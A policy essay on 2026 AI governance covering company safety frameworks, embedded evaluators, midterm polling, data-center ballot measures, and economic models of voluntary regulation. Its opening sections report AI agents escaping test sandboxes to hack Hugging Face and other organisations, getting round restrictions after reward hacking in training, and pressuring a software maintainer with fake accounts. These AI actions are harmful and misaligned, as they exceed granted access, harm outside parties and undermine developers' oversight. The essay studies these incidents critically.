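According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also got into the company's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring.

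OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI later admitted that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round restrictions, which may have taught them to do it more.

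Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, first disclosed it in mid-July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had caused it (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). A week later Hugging Face published a 23-page report, and Forlini (2026) complained in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI had offered only seven bullet points. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August.

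It is hard to name a published rule that OpenAI broke. Under its framework, a model with "High" capabilities needs strong safeguards before release, and only a "Critical" one also needs them during development. A separate document that OpenAI wrote in May 2026 to meet its legal duties covers internal models only "in some cases". The company's worst accident therefore happened in an area that its promises barely covered. A company can keep every promise and still be unsafe if those promises leave out important risks.

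#### OpenAI's two pauses

After the breach, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then gradually let the work resume under tighter controls. On 18 August, OpenAI also announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

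OpenAI had not previously monitored every training run or test in which models used tools. It now requires this for every model at least as capable as Sol. If staff cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. No law required the company to take on this expense, which is large for a company short of computing power.

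The pause was also the first serious test of OpenAI's framework. On 7 August the company decided that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. The framework required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had worked out adequate safeguards. By 18 August OpenAI had set new requirements. Some work on Astra already met them, and much of the rest was still on hold. OpenAI can fairly claim that it followed the framework, but within eleven days the company itself had written the missing safeguards, judged them adequate and allowed work to resume.

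The new controls did not hold for long. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company had announced stronger barriers between its models and the internet only a month earlier. It reacted quickly and openly, this time stopping all training and testing of its most capable models. It now runs frontier training without live internet access, can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and requires a written safety case before a model moves from research to use by staff.

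#### Anthropic's incidents and the British test

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems in three incidents, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests. The search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found it in August, in additional transcripts they came across while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

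The fourth incident is good evidence for outside checks. Anthropic found it, not METR, but the company might have missed it if it had not been preparing its records for someone else to read.

In all four cases the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the mistake, rather than the models' goals, best explained the incidents, but later retreated from that claim. Its scaling policy would not have helped much, because Anthropic had removed the references to cyber operations in version 3.0.

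The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar incident in July when it tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute found no resulting harm. But when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

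Newer Claude models attacked less but were more likely to say they were being tested, so it is unclear how much safer they are. Because the institute set up this test, it is weaker evidence against Anthropic than the other four incidents. In September, Anthropic promised to assess the model's behaviour, and in October it published the assessment and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

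### What outside evaluators can see and say

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, asks AI companies to let evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, so that problems can be found long before a model's release. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both promised to allow this.

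| Arrangement | Access | What the company can do | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic, 20 October | The internal version of one risk report | Veto the review or redact any of it | Disclose the terms and any redactions |
| METR's deeper access at Anthropic, from October | Employee-like access for six METR staff | Redact non-public information, but not veto a report | Say whether the findings depended on redacted material |
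| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November | Agreed topics, for a limited time | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay | Publish independently |

#### METR and Anthropic

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May, when it judged that part of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Anthropic's next report, in August, raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also highlights Anthropic's admission that its filters for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap the company failed to notice for eleven months. The public knows about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic had kept these protections as a firm commitment when it dropped the pause, so this is one of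 the clearest cases of a company falling short of its own rules.

METR described its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), as lightweight. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Models' capabilities are growing quickly, so this should worry anyone who relies on self-policing. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it without redactions.

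Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to avoid helping competitors, but readers have to take METR's word for its conclusions, much as they previously had to take Anthropic's.

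METR could still publish a finding that was awkward for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If so, Anthropic had either failed to notice or interpreted the threshold too generously. A company that evaluates its own models will always be tempted to interpret its thresholds generously, and the obvious remedy is review by an outsider with access to the data.

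Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the people it checks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also objects to Amodei's comparison with the government supervisors who work inside banks, because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors. The November findings suggest that METR is more independent in practice than Gyges feared, but they do not answer the objection that it lacks a bank supervisor's authority.

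#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are Apollo, METR, the research organisation Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Transluce will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

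Altman promised "employee level" access on 12 September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors and its decision to invite them voluntarily, but thought the company had fallen short of Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as a way to meet the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. The accord was easier to meet because its wording was vague.

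The most useful term may be the one Apollo Research negotiated to let it publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). An assessor with this right can say when it was not allowed to see something important, and a company that hides too much will get bad publicity.

Better access would not solve everything. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make standard safety claims that anyone could prove or disprove. A good score on an alignment test, for example, may only mean that the model has learned to pass that test. This problem applies equally to government inspectors, so a clean report from any evaluator deserves less trust than a clean financial audit.

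### Whether voluntary practice has deepened or given way

The evidence that AI companies' self-policing has deepened is stronger than critics usually admit. In 2023 the companies promised to let outsiders test their models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. By late 2026, evaluators were working inside two of the leading developers and publishing criticism of at least one of them. OpenAI also delayed its most important model.

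Amodei made a similar argument about money in a public reply to the safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He listed steps that had cost Anthropic business: supporting California's safety law when regulation was unpopular, delaying its Mythos model, building strict biological filters and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's criticisms included the end of the pause commitment, the letter to Congress and a compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use. Amodei accepted that some of these were mistakes but defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility.

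Both lists are accurate, but Anthropic chose the costly steps on Amodei's list as the occasions arose, while the pause commitment was meant to settle the decision in advance, for a time when the company might no longer want to stop. Self-regulation depends most on promises of this kind, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it was ever used.

OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence on the other side, since the company stopped valuable work. But it paused after its models had hacked another company, and Alabama subpoenaed it within days of the first announcement. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, says that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior safety staff had already gone. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had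 said that its own safeguards made one unnecessary, although Cotra notes that by late September Anthropic too had reported slowing some training.

The companies' promises to disclose information and give outsiders access have held up fairly well, despite delays and redactions, but their promises to stop have depended on what management thought at the time. A law that required only reports and audits would mostly require what the better companies already do, though it would also bind the others. The case for legally requiring companies to stop a dangerous model is much stronger.

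One episode fits the optimistic view better than either of OpenAI's big pauses. The day before it admitted to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI revealed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had cut off its staff's access to a model built for very long tasks. Employees had seen the model fail in ways that the standard tests had missed, and OpenAI used those failures to build new tests.

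## How AI risk became an election issue

AI was prominent in the 2026 campaign mainly because of data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Candidates argued about where companies could build them and who would pay for their electricity. Model safety, the subject of the accord, played a much smaller part. The new Congress could therefore deal with most of what angered voters without regulating how companies test their models.

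### Three theories of why an issue takes off

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why governments suddenly act on a problem they have ignored for years. Officials notice problems, experts and advocates work on solutions, and elections change who holds power, but these things mostly happen separately. When they line up, a "policy window" opens, and somebody has to push a proposal through before it closes. Advocates have often promoted a favourite proposal for years before a problem arises that it might fix.

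By November 2026 AI met all of Kingdon's conditions for a policy window. Models had broken out of tests and hacked companies, members of Congress had written dozens of bills, and voters had taken both houses away from the Republicans. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, predicted much of this near the start of the year. He expected a window to open soon after the new Congress took office and to close as the presidential primaries approached, probably from late 2027. Politicians who want to campaign on an issue have a reason not to settle it first. Leicht also expected lawmakers to use the window for their own priorities, so bills about frontier models may struggle even if it is a good time for AI bills in general.

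In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which public concern rises and then fades. Experts first worry about a problem that the public ignores. Then something alarms the public, and people briefly believe that the country can fix it. When they learn what the fix would cost, they lose interest and move on to a newer issue. The laws and agencies that politicians create at the height of the alarm tend to outlive it, so supporters of regulation have a reason to act quickly.

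Alarm over data centers rose fast. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says they were a practical non-issue as recently as 2025. Whether the alarm will fade is harder to say. Downs thought an issue was most likely to fade if it hurt only a minority, if many people benefited from the way things were, and if it stopped being exciting. The dangers of frontier models fit this description well, since escaped models have so far harmed a few organisations while millions of people enjoy using chatbots. Electricity bills fit it badly because nearly every household gets one, so anger about data centers could easily outlast fear of the models they run.

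In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, harms or could have harmed a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is a good example. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade before the spill, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

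AI's closest equivalent to an oil spill as a focusing event is OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July 2026, though it seems to have had that effect in Washington and hardly anywhere else. The AI Kill Switch Act was before Congress within days of OpenAI's admission, but voters reacted much less. The hack harmed a company most of them had never heard of, and it produced no images comparable to those of oil-covered birds. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September poll in which 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last on a list of 13 issues. The poll's sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician who campaigns for AI rules and presumably hoped AI would rank higher.

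### What Americans think of AI

Polls measure both what people think about AI and how much the issue matters to them, and the two are easy to confuse. The best evidence on opinion is a survey by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

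Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) also reports that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. AP-NORC published the poll on 8 October but finished the interviews the day before Trump signed the accord, so respondents were not judging the accord.

The Democrats gained little from his unpopularity on AI. When asked which party would handle it better, 23% of respondents chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% said they could trust neither.

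About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China. But respondents did not have to choose between human control and benefits such as faster medical research or cheaper products.

The September poll for Bores's organisation also found broad agreement that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. That is weaker evidence, because very few people will side with billionaires against the public. The poll's finding that half of voters think AI is moving too fast is more useful, because it is consistent with AP-NORC's.

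### How much AI weighed in the vote

How much voters appear to care about AI risk depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) collects the main voter surveys, including the AP Voter Poll, which sampled about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
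| Poll for Bores's organisation, September | 1,502 registered voters | Which of 13 issues they care about | AI came last | Gold |
| NBC News poll, October | Voters nationally | The most important issue facing the country | 3% said AI data centers | Reason |
| TrueDot.ai, 29 October | 1,952 registered voters | The most important issue in their vote | 3% said data centers, 14th of 15 issues | Lundry |
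| AP Voter Poll, November | About 80,000 voters | How much AI data centers mattered to their vote | About 25% said "crucial" | Lundry |
| NBC News exit poll, November | People who had voted | Whether AI and data centers were a factor in their vote for Congress | 23% said crucial and 33% major | Lundry |

People who have to pick one issue almost never pick AI. When they can choose as many important issues as they like, over half include AI along with many others. In the NBC exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement.

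In a poll that OpenAI paid for, TrueDot split its sample at random to measure how much the wording matters. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% reported an influence. People seem reluctant to say that something did not matter when the question assumes that it did. The exit polls' majority for "crucial" or "major" may be too high for the same reason.

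The exit polls also did not cover the safety of frontier models. NBC put "AI and data centers" together, so a voter furious about a power bill and a voter afraid of engineered pandemics would have given the same answer. The AP asked only about AI data centers.

These polls can't be read as a trend because each used a different list of issues. The clearest long series is YouGov's tracking of voters' top issue. Inflation has led it since 2022, and AI has never been close. On the eve of the election, inflation was 19 points ahead of jobs and the economy and 23 ahead of immigration. Reason points out that 3% is still a real increase from 2024, when practically nobody would have named data centers as the country's main problem.

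Leicht argues that the numbers are low because once an aspect of AI starts to matter to people, they stop calling it AI and tell pollsters they are worried about prices, jobs or the power of rich men. He is probably partly right, but the argument is dangerous for anyone who wants AI to be important, because almost any poll result would fit it.

### Bills, jobs, children and control

AI risk became an election issue mainly because of electricity bills. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, 23% chose higher bills, 15% strain on the grid, 15% harm from AI and 13% water use. A University of Houston poll found that 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electric bill. Many households were already struggling, and Lundry cites a Consumer Reports survey in which one in five Americans said they had cut back on groceries to pay for power.

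Researchers at the University of Massachusetts got a slightly different answer by letting people explain their views in their own words. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), they describe an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centers in their communities. Respondents mentioned environmental damage most often (28%), and 15% mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life.

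People in both parties worried about AI taking jobs. Fortune quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who said his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs like his. He could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day. Unlike opponents of data centers, who could often point to the field where a developer wanted to build, voters worried about jobs had nothing obvious to vote against.

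Children's safety mattered more in state politics. Rhode Island enacted chatbot safeguards in June, and legislators in Utah and South Carolina returned to their online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* (2026). A Maryland senator whose earlier AI bills had stalled expected one on children's chatbots to do better next year.

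Loss of control is the concern most closely related to the accord. Almost everyone agrees with it when pollsters raise it, and the summer's incidents made it seem much less like science fiction, but there is little sign that it changed how people voted. Politicians therefore have public support to act on frontier safety, but they are unlikely to lose their seats if they don't.

### The local votes on data centers

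Voters sided with restricting data centers in 40 of the 41 local measures counted in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. They passed 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them. Five of these were complete bans, in California, Florida and Ohio, and twelve were partial bans, mostly in Ohio and Kansas.

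Lundry's tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), lists 47 measures in 10 states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them. The totals depend on what counts as a data center measure. The tracker includes votes on zoning, agreements with developers and advisory questions. These were landslides on any count, and the restricting side won about 73% of roughly 260,000 votes.

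The most striking results came from Wilmington, Ohio, where the city council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but voters still overturned all four by about 80%.

Voters were much less keen on procedures. Lundry sorted the measures by type and averaged the share for the restricting side:

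| Type of measure | Number | Average for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on allowing data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a particular project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rules about process that do not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set conditions for data centers that wanted a tax break and passed with 87%. The restricting side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a procedural rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects.

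These results may not reflect opinion across the whole country. Most of the places that voted had a data center nearby or were expecting one, while midterm elections draw more than 100 million voters. Opinion depends heavily on how close the data center would be. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 65% opposed having one in their own town.

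Still, the opposition goes well beyond those towns. In the CBS News exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. NBC also reported 76%, but the two networks have long shared an exit poll, so this is probably the same finding. In Ohio, where 21 of the measures were on the ballot, 71% of respondents favoured a temporary ban on new data centers in a poll cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

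### The AI industry's money

AI companies and their investors were on both sides of the election. The largest network, Leading the Future, is a group of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not give the money to candidates. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife were also among its biggest donors.

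Public First, the opposing network, wants stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, set it up with one super PAC for each party and a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* (Urwin, 2026) describes the launch. By February, Anthropic had announced that it had given the nonprofit $20 million. Meta founded its own super PACs to help candidates who oppose strict state AI rules.

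Brockman's side and Anthropic's later signed the same accord, but they had spent most of the year funding opposing positions on whether AI needed binding rules. An industry needs more agreement than that to govern itself.

AI super PACs in both camps together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. This is a lot of money for a new issue, but it was about 2% of the $4.0 billion in independent spending that outside groups of all kinds reported on congressional races up to 13 November (PaidForPolitics, *2026 races*, 2026).

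AI money achieved little in the election. Leading the Future started with around $100 million in August 2025 and had just over $20 million left after the election. Its largest effort in a competitive November race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. Leading the Future's overall win rate would overstate its influence, because most of the roughly $10 million it spent in the general election went to candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

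### Alex Bores in New York

The most expensive fight over AI was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier model safety. He ran for the open seat in New York's 12th congressional district, and Leading the Future made him its main target.

The attack gave Bores a lot of free publicity. Leicht, writing months before the vote, found the network's decision to attack him puzzling, because it let Bores make his case for AI rules on national television. Leicht still expected him to lose, simply because most candidates in a crowded primary do.

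Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Their combined spending was nearly 30% of what AI super PACs spent on congressional races during the cycle. In June, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future could call this a win, and the result may have frightened a few legislators elsewhere. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network had not replaced a supporter of AI rules with an opponent. Public First had outspent its opponents by almost two to one and still lost. Lasher was also a former aide to the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, an advantage that can win a primary even when AI is not an issue. The race is poor evidence for almost every claim people have made about it, except perhaps that very large sums from AI donors can cancel each other out.

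### Doug Fiefia in Utah

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, ran in a much cheaper race with a clearer result. He had sponsored a broad bill on AI and children's safety, then dropped it under pressure from the industry and the White House. At that point the industry's strategy seemed to be working. Leading the Future had threatened to support opponents of legislators who wanted state AI rules, and Trump had threatened the states with lawsuits and funding cuts in his December 2025 order.

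Fiefia then ran for the state Senate and beat an incumbent backed by Leading the Future. This must have been a contest within his own party, because PYMNTS, summarising a Politico report, described the result on 2 September, two months before the general election. He now plans to revive the bill, saying "the landscape has changed dramatically."

The timing makes his win more informative than most of the November results, because a swing to the Democrats cannot explain how one Republican beat another. It shows that a politician could defy the industry's best-funded network in a conservative state and still win, and other legislators will have noticed. But people choose state senators for many local reasons, so the win does not prove that Republican voters wanted AI rules.

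### Whether AI decided votes or rode the swing

The argument that AI moved votes rests first on the success of candidates who campaigned against data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat by about five points after running advertisements that called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". A Republican Party memo in August had reportedly called data centers an "anchor" around Husted's neck. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took hard lines on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The University of Massachusetts researchers suggest that links to an unpopular industry may have hurt Republicans.

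Most of this has a simpler explanation. Before the election, high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses for the president's party all pointed to a Democratic victory, as Garofalo (2026) acknowledges in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*. Democrats were winning nearly everywhere, so they would also win in places where they talked about data centers.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that, in an early count, 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans were AI "boosters" on the magazine's scorecard. But the scorecard rates congressional Republicans in general as leaning towards the booster side on data centers, so most of the losers would have been boosters even if AI had not affected any votes. To show that voters punished boosters, Newsweek would need to compare the losers with Republicans in similar districts who kept their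 seats.

Although Reason broadly considers it a data center election, it reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. Its explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set the parties apart. Democrats may also have used these advertisements more in districts that were harder to win. Both explanations are possible, but neither suggests that the issue gave Democrats a decisive advantage.

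The super PACs' results weaken the case that AI was decisive. Public First backed Republicans who wanted stronger AI safeguards, and Leading the Future backed Republicans who did not. If voters had been judging candidates on AI rules, the first group should have done clearly better in close races. Most candidates in both groups lost, which is what a general swing against Republicans would produce.

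Individual voters were not very consistent either. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed them and still voted Republican. Because three-quarters of voters opposed data centers, the issue could not separate the two parties' supporters very well.

Democrats do have an advantage on data centers. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that a Hart Research poll for the advocacy group Climate Power found a 21-point lead for the party on the issue among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power wants data centers to be a Democratic issue, so the poll may overstate the lead. Even so, the lead is far larger than the two-point gap AP-NORC found when it asked which party would handle AI better.

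Data centers probably added somewhat to the Democrats' margins, mostly by giving people who were angry about prices something local to blame. Lundry takes a similar view and calls the election an affordability election. Nothing in the polls suggests that AI by itself decided who controls Congress, and there is even less sign that frontier AI safety did.

### What voters have and have not asked for

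Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, draws a stronger conclusion from the result, citing the local measures and the exit polls as evidence that candidates who promised AI rules won. She then discusses catastrophic risk and an updated FRONTIER Act, which would let the government order developers to fix or pause dangerous models.

Her bill may be a good idea, but the local measures do not show that voters asked for it. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that, in Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that could cost the state nearly $3.3 billion, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Either policy could pass without anyone testing whether a model can help make a pathogen. A data center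 ban in one Ohio town also doesn't make a model safer if the developer trains it in another state.

Voters also had little chance to choose between the parties on safety, so an election cannot give much of a mandate on it. Newsweek's scorecard put the average Republican and Democrat in Congress close together on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and far apart only on data centers.

Model safety rules are mostly procedures, such as reports, reviews and outside checks, and procedural measures did worst with voters on 3 November. Harwood's voters rejected an independent review by three to one. Five measures in small places are too few to show that Americans dislike audits, but they are no evidence that the landslide votes against data centers would translate into support for a bill like Trahan's.

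The election changed how politicians see the industry. Jeremy Kudon, who runs an industry group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, told Politico that lawmakers became more attracted to AI regulation as polls turned against AI. He has no reason to exaggerate this. In TrueDot's survey, 28% of voters said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who named the data centers themselves. A system in which six companies write their own safety rules is vulnerable to the same complaint, even if the voters who made it were thinking about a local issue such as a substation.

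AI companies could remove much of the public anger by paying the full cost of their electricity and building data centers away from residential areas, without changing how they test or monitor their models. Even if they followed the accord perfectly, they could still face angry voters in 2028, because audits don't lower household power bills.

Leicht advises safety advocates to attach frontier rules to issues voters already care about. A children's safety bill, for example, could require tests for deception and flattery in chatbots, which would also teach developers something about more dangerous models. Advocates could also attach rules to data centers, which states give developers large tax breaks to build. A state that did not want to ban data centers could offer the tax break only to companies that publish their safety audits.

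## How the threat of legislation changes what companies do voluntarily

The election made a binding AI law more likely. That could strengthen the accord, because companies may work harder to show that a law is unnecessary. It could also weaken the accord, because companies may decide that a law is coming whatever they do and save their money for complying with it. Economists have studied this choice since the 1990s, mostly in pollution control, where governments often ask companies for voluntary cuts while threatening to make them compulsory.

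### A bargain under threat

The standard model comes from Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator offers a company a deal: if the company meets a voluntary standard, there will be no law. If it refuses, lawmakers may or may not pass one. The company accepts if the voluntary standard costs no more than it would expect to pay by refusing:

cost of the voluntary standard ≤ p × cost of the law

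Here p is the chance that the law passes if the company refuses, which is the legislative threat.

Suppose *a* measures how strict a safety standard is. A company that designs its own safety work pays *a*² million dollars, so each step up costs more than the last. The law would set *a* at 10 and cost the company $150 million. Meeting the same standard voluntarily would cost $100 million, because the company could choose the cheapest methods and would need fewer lawyers.

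If the law has a 20% chance of passing, refusing the deal has an expected cost of 0.2 × 150, or 30, so the company will accept any standard up to about 5.5, since 5.5² is roughly 30. If the chance rises to 60%, the expected cost is 90, and the company will accept a standard up to about 9.5. At two in three, it will voluntarily accept everything the law would have required.

These are upper limits, and what the company promises depends on how well each side bargains. If the regulator cares only about the average result, a 20% chance of a standard of 10 is worth 2 to it, so any deal between 2 and 5.5 leaves both sides better off. In a companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) show that such a deal always exists with a single company, and that a bigger threat generally makes the deal stricter. A big enough threat can produce the level that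 is best for society, though it may not.

AI companies' safety frameworks have roughly tracked the threat of legislation, loosening when it fell and tightening when it rose. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, three months after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, one of its reasons was that the federal government had become less interested in safety. OpenAI tightened its rules in August 2026, when Congress had several new bills on dangerous models. But competition was growing when the companies loosened their rules, and OpenAI tightened its rules just after its models had hacked another company. Changes in the threat of legislation may have been a minor cause each time.

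A voluntary agreement can also be a sign that there was little threat of legislation. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) examines schemes in which a government offers companies modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. In Lyon's model, these schemes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out anything stronger. Earlier economists had treated them as a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation. The accord looks a lot like the schemes in Lyon's model. The signers got a White House ceremony and the president's praise, and made vague promises at a time when the president opposed legislation and Congress was stuck.

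### When the law may come anyway

The basic model assumes that a deal removes the threat of legislation. The White House cannot offer AI companies such a deal, because Trump can veto a federal bill but cannot bind the next president or veto a state law.

A simple extension, which is not part of Segerson and Miceli's paper, allows for this by adding q, the chance of a law even if the company keeps its promise. The company now pays for the voluntary standard and may have to pay for the law as well. It accepts only if a² + (q × 150) is no more than p × 150, which gives:

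a² ≤ (p − q) × 150

| Chance of a law if the company refuses (p) | Chance if it complies (q) | Most it will spend voluntarily | Strictest standard it will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 30 | 5.5 |
| 60% | 0% | 90 | 9.5 |
| 60% | 50% | 15 | 3.9 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |

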